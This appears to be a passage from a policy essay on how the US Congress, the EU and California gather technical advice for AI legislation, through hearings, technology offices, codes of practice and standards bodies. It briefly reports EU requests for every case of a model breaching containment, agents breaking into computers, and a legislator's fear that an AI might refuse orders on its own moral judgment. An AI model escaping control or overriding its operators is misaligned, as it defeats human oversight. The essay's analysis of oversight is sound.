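Unlike New York's task force on automated decisions, evaluators inside a company would have systems to examine. They could test earlier versions of a model as well as the one the company wants to release, compare test results with logs of real use, and repeat a test after an update. In September, Schiff called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), though the proposal to place government evaluators there comes from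 the SAFE AI Act.

However, examiners who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their view of what is normal, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating examiners between companies would help with the first problem, but they would then know each company's systems less well. They also couldn't remove the basic limits on testing, since they would be examining the same models with much the same methods.

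The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a specified level of human oversight. These powers are useful because they don't depend on predicting a model's behaviour correctly. If a company increases an agent's independence in small steps, monitoring can reveal what the previous test missed before the next step. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, the evaluators would not have been required until the middle of 2028.

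## Hearings, lobbyists and technical staff in legislatures

The three federal proposals would have Congress decide how much a test can reveal about an AI agent's behaviour. Few members have any training in that subject, so Congress relies on witnesses, lobbyists and staff. How much these advisers can improve a bill depends partly on who chose them and whether they speak before or after it is drafted.

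### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

In the US Congress, a committee's chair usually has the most say in choosing witnesses. Each witness submits a written statement, summarises it aloud and answers each member's questions for a few minutes. Hearings on a new subject often take place before anyone has drafted a bill, so a witness can influence the main idea of a later bill, but there is no wording yet to correct.

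Half a year after ChatGPT appeared, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee invited OpenAI head Sam Altman, IBM chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology who had founded AI companies, to testify. *Transcript*, a rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), shows that the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

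This was a good demonstration of what the technology could do. Blumenthal then read out ChatGPT's explanation of why it had picked those themes and called the "apparent reasoning" impressive. The explanation was less informative, since a model's explanations of its own output are unreliable.

Altman told the senators under oath that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for over six months before releasing it, and that the model was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar ability. That comparison depends on the questions the testers asked, and nobody in the room could check it.

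Altman suggested that the government require licences and tests for models above a certain level of ability. He said the agency in charge should be able to "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

Each proposal had some commercial appeal for the company behind it. A licence can protect established developers from new rivals, and rules about uses put fewer duties on a company that supplies general technology. But both were serious options, since the EU had started with rules about uses and its Parliament was then working on duties for the models themselves.

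### Following one proposal towards a bill

Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, later wrote down what they wanted, so readers can compare their texts with the testimony.

| Source | Testing | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal's opening remarks, May 2023 | Companies should have to test their systems and disclose known risks | Not mentioned |
| Altman's testimony, the same day | For models above a threshold of ability | For the same models |
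| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | A condition of the licence | For models like GPT-4 and for high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
| Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Before deployment, for weapons and loss-of-control risks | None, but penalties for companies that don't comply |

Sen. Richard Blumenthal asked for the testing duty before any of the witnesses had spoken, so it can't be credited to them. The licence is more likely to have come from a witness. Blumenthal didn't mention it in his opening remarks, Altman proposed it minutes later, and it was the first item in the framework that Blumenthal published with Hawley four months afterwards. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that calls for an agency and licences "echo" Altman's testimony.

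The similarity between the senators' plan and Altman's proposal is weak evidence that he influenced them. Governments have long licensed drugs and nuclear plants, so the senators could have thought of licensing AI without him. They also went beyond his proposal by covering facial recognition and wanting people to be able to sue AI companies.

Blumenthal still listed the licence among the framework's principles at a 2024 hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, but the bill left it out. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* describes a bill that requires tests and has the Energy Department collect data for possible later rules. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would bring licensing back, but it came three and a half years after Altman's hearing, with other proposals in between. At most, Altman's idea probably influenced a framework that did not make licensing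 law.

Witnesses sometimes keep advising lawmakers after a hearing ends. Altman described three steps to Senator John Kennedy: an agency, safety standards that included a test of whether a model can copy itself, and independent audits. Kennedy asked for the details in writing and Altman promised to send them, according to a transcript on Hygonews. A list of tests is more useful to a drafter than a five-minute speech, but other experts can't correct the list unless they see it.

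### Who testified, and what senators took from it

The subcommittee held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the witnesses by affiliation and concluded that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the list is more mixed than that suggests. Of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings, eight worked for technology companies, and Leach counts two professors, Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly industry. The others included three people from the media business and New Hampshire's secretary of state. The final hearing was for critics with inside knowledge of AI companies.

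Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's way of talking and dropped its qualifications. Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal named curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses", without saying that AI couldn't do this yet.

The order of events makes it harder to trace the senators' ideas to the witnesses. Blumenthal mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening remarks in May, before Altman spoke. Leach also pairs a statement by NVIDIA's chief scientist that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the NVIDIA witness at the third. Senators and executives may both have taken these ideas from the press, or from each other in private, and counting themes in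 transcripts can't show which.

Critics of the industry can spread technical mistakes too. Leach writes that AI models copy instead of learning. That is hard to reconcile with the extraction experiments, in which Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost none of *Sandman Slim* even though it was trained on the whole book.

### The AI Insight Forums

In the autumn of 2023, four senators led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, tried another format, holding nine closed sessions on subjects from elections to explainability. The senators chose the guests and moderated while the guests argued with one another. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests.

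Meeting in private had some advantages. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and spoke about explainability, told Lazzaro that the senators asked strong questions and that nobody was performing for television. He also saw about 80 congressional staff members taking notes, who may have been the more important audience because staff do most of the drafting. But Capps was a guest with a product to sell, and outsiders had no recording to check his praise against.

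Critics called the first session a photo opportunity for technology executives. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* records that the algorithm auditor Deb Raji and the trade union leader Liz Shuler also attended, although Lazzaro says that only executives did. Some senators complained that they couldn't make remarks or ask questions themselves.

The organisers, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. Its passage on explanations is technically careful. The group wrote that where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, the opacity of some systems "may be unacceptable". This wording treats opacity as a property of certain models and leaves open the option of deliberately keeping those models out of certain uses. But the group only encouraged committees to explore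 "if and when" a duty to explain is needed.

The roadmap backs a few bills by number, recommends at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, and leaves the drafting to committees. One subject on its list did become law. The roadmap supported considering legislation on intimate images shared without consent, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-generated ones. But that bill had its own sponsors and campaigners, and the roadmap proposed no wording for it. The forums may well have taught senators and staff a great deal, but senators gathered the advice before there was a bill for it to change.

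Anna Lenhart, a former IBM employee then studying for a doctorate, was among those who thought Congress had already heard enough experts. She was pleased that Blumenthal and Hawley had not waited for "a series of insight forums". She also doubted that one licensing body could know enough about everything from self-driving cars to housing, according to an article excerpted in the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License*.

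### Two experiments on what gets through

Legislators choose whom they listen to, so it is hard to tell whether advice changes their minds or only confirms what they already think. A field experiment can help, because researchers randomly assign which legislators receive the advice.

Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff of Purdue University ran an experiment with an AI think tank in late 2021. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how they sent one of six e-mails to every US state legislator, about 7,300 in all. Some received expert information with fact sheets. Others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or an account of the technological rivalry with China. A control group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website.

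*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* measured engagement by whether an office clicked on the material or signed up for or attended a webinar. According to the abstract, expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control e-mail, and stories raised it by 34%. The study treats the two as equally effective.

This is good evidence about how to get a legislator's attention, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote a better law. Clicks don't measure whether the reader understood the fact sheet, and an aide may have done the clicking. It is also slightly worrying that a vivid story that gets the technology wrong might attract just as much attention. The story about Williams happens to teach an accurate lesson, that a face-matching system can identify the wrong person with high confidence.

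Legislators responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed AI laws. Those with the least help were therefore harder to reach, even though inexperience with AI made legislators more interested.

Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings changed legislators' positions on bills. Working for a caucus in a southern state's legislature, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random from a set of 16. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers, and *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) uses such experiments to show that information affects the positions legislators take. This work was not about AI, and a changed position is not necessarily a better one, but researchers could use the same design for AI bills. For example, they could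 brief a random half of a committee on how fine-tuning works and then compare the amendments each half proposes.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1974 to 1995 Congress had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither party could direct OTA's work alone. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, and the board decided which to start.

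For each study, OTA's staff assembled an advisory panel of specialists and interested parties, which could include companies, unions and campaigners. The panel criticised the drafts, but the staff wrote the report and were responsible for it, so the people who knew most about a technology were involved without writing the conclusions. Reports set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one.

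That procedure would have suited California's dispute over personal data in model weights, in which senators heard only two descriptions, both wrong. A panel with an engineer from each side and someone who had run extraction tests could have told them that models memorise some texts but not others.

It is difficult to prove that even an office like OTA influenced a law. In 1983 OTA reported that there was little scientific evidence for using polygraphs to screen employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from doing so. The law is consistent with the report, but unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for it.

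Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and a conservative movement that resented independent analysis. The new Republican majority had also promised to cut Congress's own spending, and critics had complained for years that the reports duplicated other agencies' work and took too long. The complaint about speed is worth taking seriously because a study often took more than a year, while SB 1047 went from its first major amendments to its final vote in about five months.

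### Auditors, researchers and borrowed experts

Two other congressional agencies took over part of the work. The Congressional Research Service writes background reports and answers members' questions, often in confidential memos. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits federal programmes, set up a science and technology team in 2019. It produces full technology assessments with policy options, as well as two-page summaries for members.

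*Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) lists a 2023 overview of AI from the Congressional Research Service and a 2021 framework from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO's framework is for agencies and others that run AI systems, and it can help an inspector decide what to ask. It wasn't written to help legislators judge whether a particular clause is feasible.

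The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. These fellows work more closely with the people drafting bills than other outside experts do. They can point out during drafting, for example, that nobody can shut down a model whose weights people have downloaded.

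Who pays a fellow's salary matters for the same reason. Legislators choose their fellows, but an outside organisation usually selects the candidates and pays their salaries. Critics objected to the Horizon fellowship because much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, which was concerned about catastrophic AI risks. A fellow's contribution to a bill is nearly impossible to trace, because offices keep drafts private and the finished bill carries only the legislator's name.

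### Westminster and Brussels

The British and European Parliaments kept the kind of office that Congress closed. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989, and the European Parliament's panel, still known by its old initials, STOA, dates from 1987.

| Office | Who chooses the subjects | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| OTA | Committee chairs and a two-party board | Long reports with policy options |
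| GAO's science team | Mostly committees, through requests and laws | Assessments and two-page summaries |
| POST | A board of members of both houses and outside experts | Short briefings, usually about four pages |
| STOA | A panel of members of the European Parliament | Studies, many by outside researchers |

POST is the fastest of the four at getting a readable briefing to every member. Doctoral students on placements of about three months write many of its briefings, and outside specialists review them. In 2020 it published one on interpretable machine learning, a problem that the GDPR's drafters had addressed only in a recital. At four pages, it was short enough for a busy member to read. Britain has not passed a dedicated AI law, so the briefing's effect cannot be traced in one.

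The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots raised the idea of "electronic persons", which experts soon attacked. Its preamble cites a STOA study on the ethics of robots and similar machines, so members included the idea even though they had technical advice and acknowledged it.

Citations are therefore a poor measure of such an office's influence, because they show that someone knew of a study but not which words it changed. Asking members whether they found a study useful is also unreliable, since people may value advice that supports what they already wanted. A better evaluation would check how many of the clauses that staff called unworkable in a briefing survived to the final vote, and compare them with similar clauses on which nobody had given a briefing.

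### Attempts to rebuild capacity in 2026

On 29 October 2026, Representative Mark Takano and four colleagues introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Two of the four, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte, have also written major AI proposals. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would report on new technologies, coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and answer questions within two weeks.

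The two-week deadline responds to the old complaint about speed. That is enough time to find out whether a developer can recall published weights, but far too little to study how well training compute predicts danger, so the office would still need to do longer studies before anyone asked for them. Takano also wants members to receive "informed and unbiased feedback on legislation", as quoted in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). If that means comments on draft clauses, it could be the most valuable part of the plan, because it would involve experts once there is a text to correct.

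The bill provides no money. Will puts the most recent request at $6 million. At $200,000 a person, including overheads, that would pay for 30 people to cover AI, biotechnology, energy and all other subjects. Some could be scientists on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. The office would therefore need a rule to stop an AI company's employee from assessing a bill that regulates that company.

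Earlier attempts failed, and this bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. The idea is popular among people who write about Congress. Tudor (2026) argued for it in October in *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad*, and Brookings' *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment* did so years earlier.

A new office would also need members who use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a well-designed office would get members to bring their questions early. There is some reason to doubt this, because Fagan and McGee (2022), in *Problem Solving and Demand for Expert Information in Congress*, found that requests for expert reports rise when an issue gets little public attention. If AI follows that pattern, members will ask for the least analysis when AI is prominent in public debate,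 which is also when they are most likely to legislate.

Legislators have questions that a technical office could answer. At a House roundtable in April 2026, described in Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because of its own conclusion about "moral" behaviour. A technical adviser could explain that developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but whether a refusal stops anything depends on how the military connects the model to its weapons. Legislators can write a rule about that connection without settling why the model refuses.

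### Lobbyists as technical advisers

Lobbyists don't need an invitation to meet a bill's author before the first draft, send replacement wording during amendments or write to the governor after the vote. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 357 lobbyists for 535 members, roughly twelve times the number of staff that $6 million might pay for.

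Lobbyists can give legislators information that only developers have, such as how their models fail in use, what retraining costs and which safeguards they have already tried. Some of the lobbyists' objections are also correct, such as the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the compression paper. A legislature that ignored such objections would leave mistakes in its laws.

But the same letter dismissed model weights as "just numbers". Lobbyists who raise a correct objection also tend to propose cutting more of the law than the objection requires. Legislators can accept the objection without accepting the proposed cuts.

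Legislators benefit from asking for claims that someone else can test. A researcher with access could check the claim "Nobody can extract personal data from our model" in a few weeks, but would have no test to run on "This bill will end innovation". The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) makes a similar case for in-house experts, saying that Congress shouldn't rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman".

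### "Lawmakers do not understand the technology"

The claim that lawmakers don't understand AI appears in lobbying letters, newspaper columns and legislators' own speeches. Leach, drawing on work by the scholar Schneider, warns that this claim can serve the industry. If only people who fully understand a technology may regulate it, then only the companies that build it are qualified to write its rules.

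Even so, the claim is often true, and many who make it have nothing to gain from weaker rules. DeFranco and Biersmith, who write as engineers, say most policymakers can't judge whether a new AI technology is safe and must depend on experts. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the October bill, says Congress has not been adequately prepared for complex technical issues. Several members told Axios they had rarely or never used AI.

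What matters is the conclusion people draw from it. Aleksander Mądry, then a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House hearing in 2023 that Congress "cannot abdicate AI to Big Tech", according to Courthouse News. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the same hearing that the government lacked the necessary expertise, and wanted more hearings. Both used the gap in knowledge as a reason for Congress to do more. (Mądry was working for OpenAI before the end of that year, a reminder of how few people have this expertise and how many of them the companies hire.)

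Others cite the gap as a reason to wait. DeFranco and Biersmith argue that "the science needs to occur first", and recall that fear of early trains led to proposals for six-foot walls along the tracks. This is a fair warning against rules that rest on a guess about how a technology works, such as a required guarantee that a chatbot's output is true, but a weak argument against other rules. A legislature doesn't need to know why agents break into other people's computers to require companies to report such break-ins, and the reports would supply some of the missing science.

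## Expert panels, codes of practice and technical standards

A legislature without enough engineers can specify the result it wants and leave specialists to decide how to reach it. Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the system's risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". Article 8 adds that the provider must take account of the state of the art, but neither article gives a method or a numerical threshold.

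Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, compare technical standards for AI with those for food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can check a sample against it. They doubt that anyone can set similar numerical limits for high-risk AI, because the products are too varied and too new. AI standards will therefore probably describe procedures, and people will need expertise to follow them.

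A law written this way contains fewer technical assumptions, so less of it can become outdated. But someone still has to decide how to measure a risk and how much of it is acceptable, and that person may be unelected.

### Writing the Code of Practice

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the related duties rather vague. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the usual process for writing standards was too slow for the Act's timetable, so legislators also provided for a Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office had to organise its drafting.

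The European Commission says the AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and chose chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that thirteen experts wrote the Code, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Of the four working groups, one covered transparency and copyright and three covered systemic risk: how to assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshop in October 2024, according to European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

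The experts published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March. They planned to finish in May 2025 but published the final Code on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect. Companies could at least use the drafts to prepare.

This pace limited what the experts could do with the comments. If each of the 1,000 participants had sent five pages on the first draft, the 13 experts would have had 5,000 pages to read in the five weeks between the two drafts, and participants needed part of that time to write their comments.

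The clearest documented change is in the third draft, where the experts added a Model Documentation Form so that companies could keep the technical documentation required by the Act in one place. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributes the draft's improvements to feedback on the second. The announcement doesn't include who asked for the form or why, and the form concerns how companies record information about a model, not how the model works. This is evidence that the experts listened to comments, but not that a technical objection corrected a mistaken belief.

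### How much detail the Code adds

The Code turns the Act's duty to have a copyright policy into an instruction about web crawlers, the programs that collect training text. IAPP reports that crawlers must skip websites on an EU-maintained list of those known for publishing copyrighted works without permission. A company can follow that instruction, and an inspector can check that it did, without deciding whether a trained model contains a copy of a book.

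Other parts of the Code remained unclear. Under Commitment 8, companies must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist. The report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), concentrates on the measure that assigns these responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

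A compliance officer may therefore have to read the Act, the Code that explains it and a report that explains the Code. Officials can correct the Code and the report much faster than Parliament and the Council can amend the Act, but elected legislators have less control over these documents.

### Who signed

Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that do can use it to demonstrate compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign, in August 2025. The list on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

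Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either. The Act still applies to non-signatories that offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office has to judge each company's own method of compliance.

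### The AI Office's staff and its access to models

The AI Office has more than 140 employees. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary answer that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That unit alone is larger than a US congressional office covering all technologies would be on a $6 million budget.

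The Commission has also hired outside specialists. The Irish Times (2026) reports contracts with METR, which evaluates advanced models; EquiStamp, which tests them for weaknesses that people could misuse; and Epoch AI, which tracks developments in the field. Part of their work is to build tools that help officials judge how risks are changing.

Until August 2026, the AI Office could not compel companies to let it examine their models. The office depended on offers such as OpenAI's to provide access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic was also under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says the company declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came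 at short notice.

The AI Office no longer depends on such offers. It sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office still prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". Talking first is reasonable when the rules are new, but officials can't verify a company's test results just by discussing them. In November, three campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results itself, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

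### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act also created a panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Members serve renewable two-year terms and publish declarations of interest. During their term, a member can be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a model provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Most members work at universities. One member, Yoshua Bengio, supported California's SB 1047.

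The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, and the Commission can respond by demanding documents, testing the model or designating it as having systemic risk. Alerts could correct a known weakness of the compute threshold, which misses dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

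A third of the panel's members, or 20 if it is full, can also ask the Commission to request information from a company. The AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The Commission appointed the panel late. According to MLex, in August 2025 it was counting on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the twelve months before its own enforcement powers began. But applications were open until that September, and the Commission didn't appoint the experts until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those months.

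The experts have since had some influence. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case of a model breaching containment, state whether each one affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work but doesn't mention any qualified alert.

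Asking about *every* breach is a good use of expertise, because a company could otherwise limit its answer to incidents that newspapers had already uncovered. It is too early to tell whether the replies will lead the AI Office to act.

### Standards for high-risk systems

For high-risk systems such as CV-screening tools, the AI Act relies on *harmonised standards*. These are technical manuals that the Commission requests from European standards organisations, which are independent of the EU institutions. If a company follows an approved standard, authorities and courts presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Companies may ignore the standards, but must then interpret the law themselves.

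A joint committee of two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for AI. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The committee doesn't pay them, but many are paid by their employers. The experts draft in confidence and must reach consensus. National bodies then comment on the draft, the experts revise it, and the national bodies vote. Finally, the Commission checks that the published standard fits the law.

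Pouget and colleagues collected the committee's changing estimates of when it would finish.

| Date of estimate | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| May 2023 (the Commission's deadline) | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| April 2025 | 2026 for some of the work |
| May 2025 | Shortly after 2 August 2026 for most standards, much later for the rest |

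This process causes much of the delay. If one country wants a stricter test and another a looser one, the experts must compromise or risk a "no" vote and another round of drafting. They can also leave out the disputed subject, but then the standard may not cover everything the Commission asked for. Standards organisations usually accept the Commission's deadlines even when they doubt they can meet them.

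The committee also had to work from a changing text for three years, because it first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. In that time, for example, legislators softened the requirement for error-free data.

By May 2025 the Commission was considering postponing parts of the law, and when it introduced the postponement in the Digital Omnibus, it cited the late standards as one reason. A committee that works in private and doesn't answer to voters thus contributed to a 16-month delay in protections that Parliament and the Council had adopted for job and loan applicants.

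Legislators foresaw that technical standards might be late, so Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission write temporary "common specifications" if that happens. By July 2025, the Commission had given no public sign that it would do so.

| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | 13 experts chosen by the AI Office | Experts appointed by national standards bodies |
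| Who can read the drafts | Anyone | Mostly committee members and national bodies |
| How disputes end | The chairs decide on the wording | Consensus, followed by a national vote |
| Time taken | About a year from the invitation | Over two years from the formal request, and unfinished in July 2025 |

The Code's experts had an easier job, because their strictest chapter applies to only a few developers with similar products, while the standards must cover uses ranging from exam marking to border control. But the table also suggests that letting a small group decide the wording in public saves time.

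### California's expert group and SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how the state should regulate the most advanced models. They published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises the criticisms and explains how the group used them, without naming the critics.

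Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. The law adopted some of the group's main recommendations and left out others.

| The group's recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices | Adopted: large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report with each new model |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | Adopted: developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency office |
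| Protection for whistleblowers | Adopted for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Partly adopted: large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators, but need not hire any |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | Not adopted |
| Thresholds that don't rely on compute alone | Partly adopted: compute determines who is covered, and revenue determines who has the heaviest duties |

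This resemblance makes the group look more influential than it was. SB 1047 already required safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers, so Senator Scott Wiener didn't need experts to suggest these measures. The version of SB 53 he presented in February 2025, before the group had published anything, also protected whistleblowers.

The timing is better evidence of the group's influence on the transparency duties. Wiener added them in July, about three weeks after the final report, and presented them as following its recommendations. The group probably didn't invent these ideas, but it helped select the parts of a failed bill that the governor would sign.

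SB 53 adopted the recommendations that require companies to describe their own conduct and mostly left out those that would let outsiders check the descriptions. A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. An employee may report a company that doesn't follow its published safety framework, but the law gives outside researchers no right to test the model.

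### What seems to have helped

The timing of the advice seems to have mattered in both places. The experts in California could work from a failed bill, its amendments and the governor's objections, and another bill was already before the legislature. The experts who drafted the Code wrote the text themselves, after legislators had settled the duties. The standards committee started earlier than either group and had the most trouble. Experts therefore seem to help most once legislators have settled the goal but can still change the details. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on three cases that differ in many other ways.

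How much access experts need depends on their task. New York City's task force could not explain systems that the city would not show it. California's group could recommend incident reporting without examining a model, because the reasons for reporting don't depend on how any particular model works. The AI Office needs far more access, since it may have to decide whether a given model is safe enough to stay on the market.

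An expert panel's independence can limit its access to knowledge of the most advanced models, because most people who have worked with them are employed by the companies that build them. The EU keeps providers' employees off its panel and gives the AI Office the power to demand information. This could work well, but only if the AI Office shares enough of that information for the panel to give useful advice.

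Independent experts wrote the Code, but it was still disputed. According to IAPP, industry groups called it too restrictive, while safety advocates and other campaigners thought the experts had given in too often to technology companies. Each side had a reason to complain whatever the experts wrote, so criticism from both doesn't prove that the Code is balanced.

Neither case involved a strong duty to respond to advice. The California group explained how it used the comments it received, but legislators didn't have to explain why they rejected its recommendations. A legislature could require the committee handling a bill to answer each expert recommendation in writing before the final vote. This would leave a record of whether legislators rejected a proposal as unworkable, too expensive or politically impossible, and they would still be free to reject bad advice.

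### Private bodies and public choices

Suppose a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 5% of the people who could do a job, or 5,000 out of 100,000 able applicants. Engineers can measure the error rate and estimate what it would cost to halve it. Whether that many wrongful rejections are "acceptable" is a political question, and Pouget and colleagues list "acceptable to whom?" among the questions a standard could answer.

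Legislators could keep more of that decision. They could state whose interests count, set a maximum error rate for a few important uses, or require the Commission to approve such limits in public. The experts would still choose how to measure.

Critics also fear that industry will capture the process. National committees typically charge a fee to take part, and experts need someone to pay for their time and travel. A patients' group may be unable to afford one trip, let alone send someone to every meeting for three years as a large technology company can. Pouget and colleagues record complaints that well-resourced technology companies dominate the system, and calls for more public money to fund other participants.

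More people had a chance to comment on the Code, but developers still had their own workshops. Companies that signed the Code also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it. This contact is useful because the companies know what their models can do, but it becomes a problem when they help decide what counts as compliance and nobody else can check their claims.

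Many specialists seem to accept this distinction. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports repeated surveys of a small panel of experts on European AI policy. The experts gave standard-setting with industry an average score of 3.56 as a way to keep regulation flexible, close to the 3.61 they gave the AI Act's risk-based approach. But they gave an average score of only 1.95 for agreement that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes. Fewer than 20 people appear to have answered, so these figures are a guide to the arguments but don't measure opinion across the profession.

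### Dickinson's case for general law

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson thinks legislators should usually not write special rules for a new technology. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it, as they did with printing, comic books, film and video games. Dickinson would rely mainly on general rules about fraud, negligence, contracts and crime, which judges adapt case by case.

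Dickinson argues that legislators lack the scattered, changing knowledge that detailed rules require, and that large companies have more to gain from shaping those rules than any individual voter does. Dickinson also warns of *ossification*, in which the procedures for changing official rules become so slow that agencies turn to informal guidance, for which they are less accountable.

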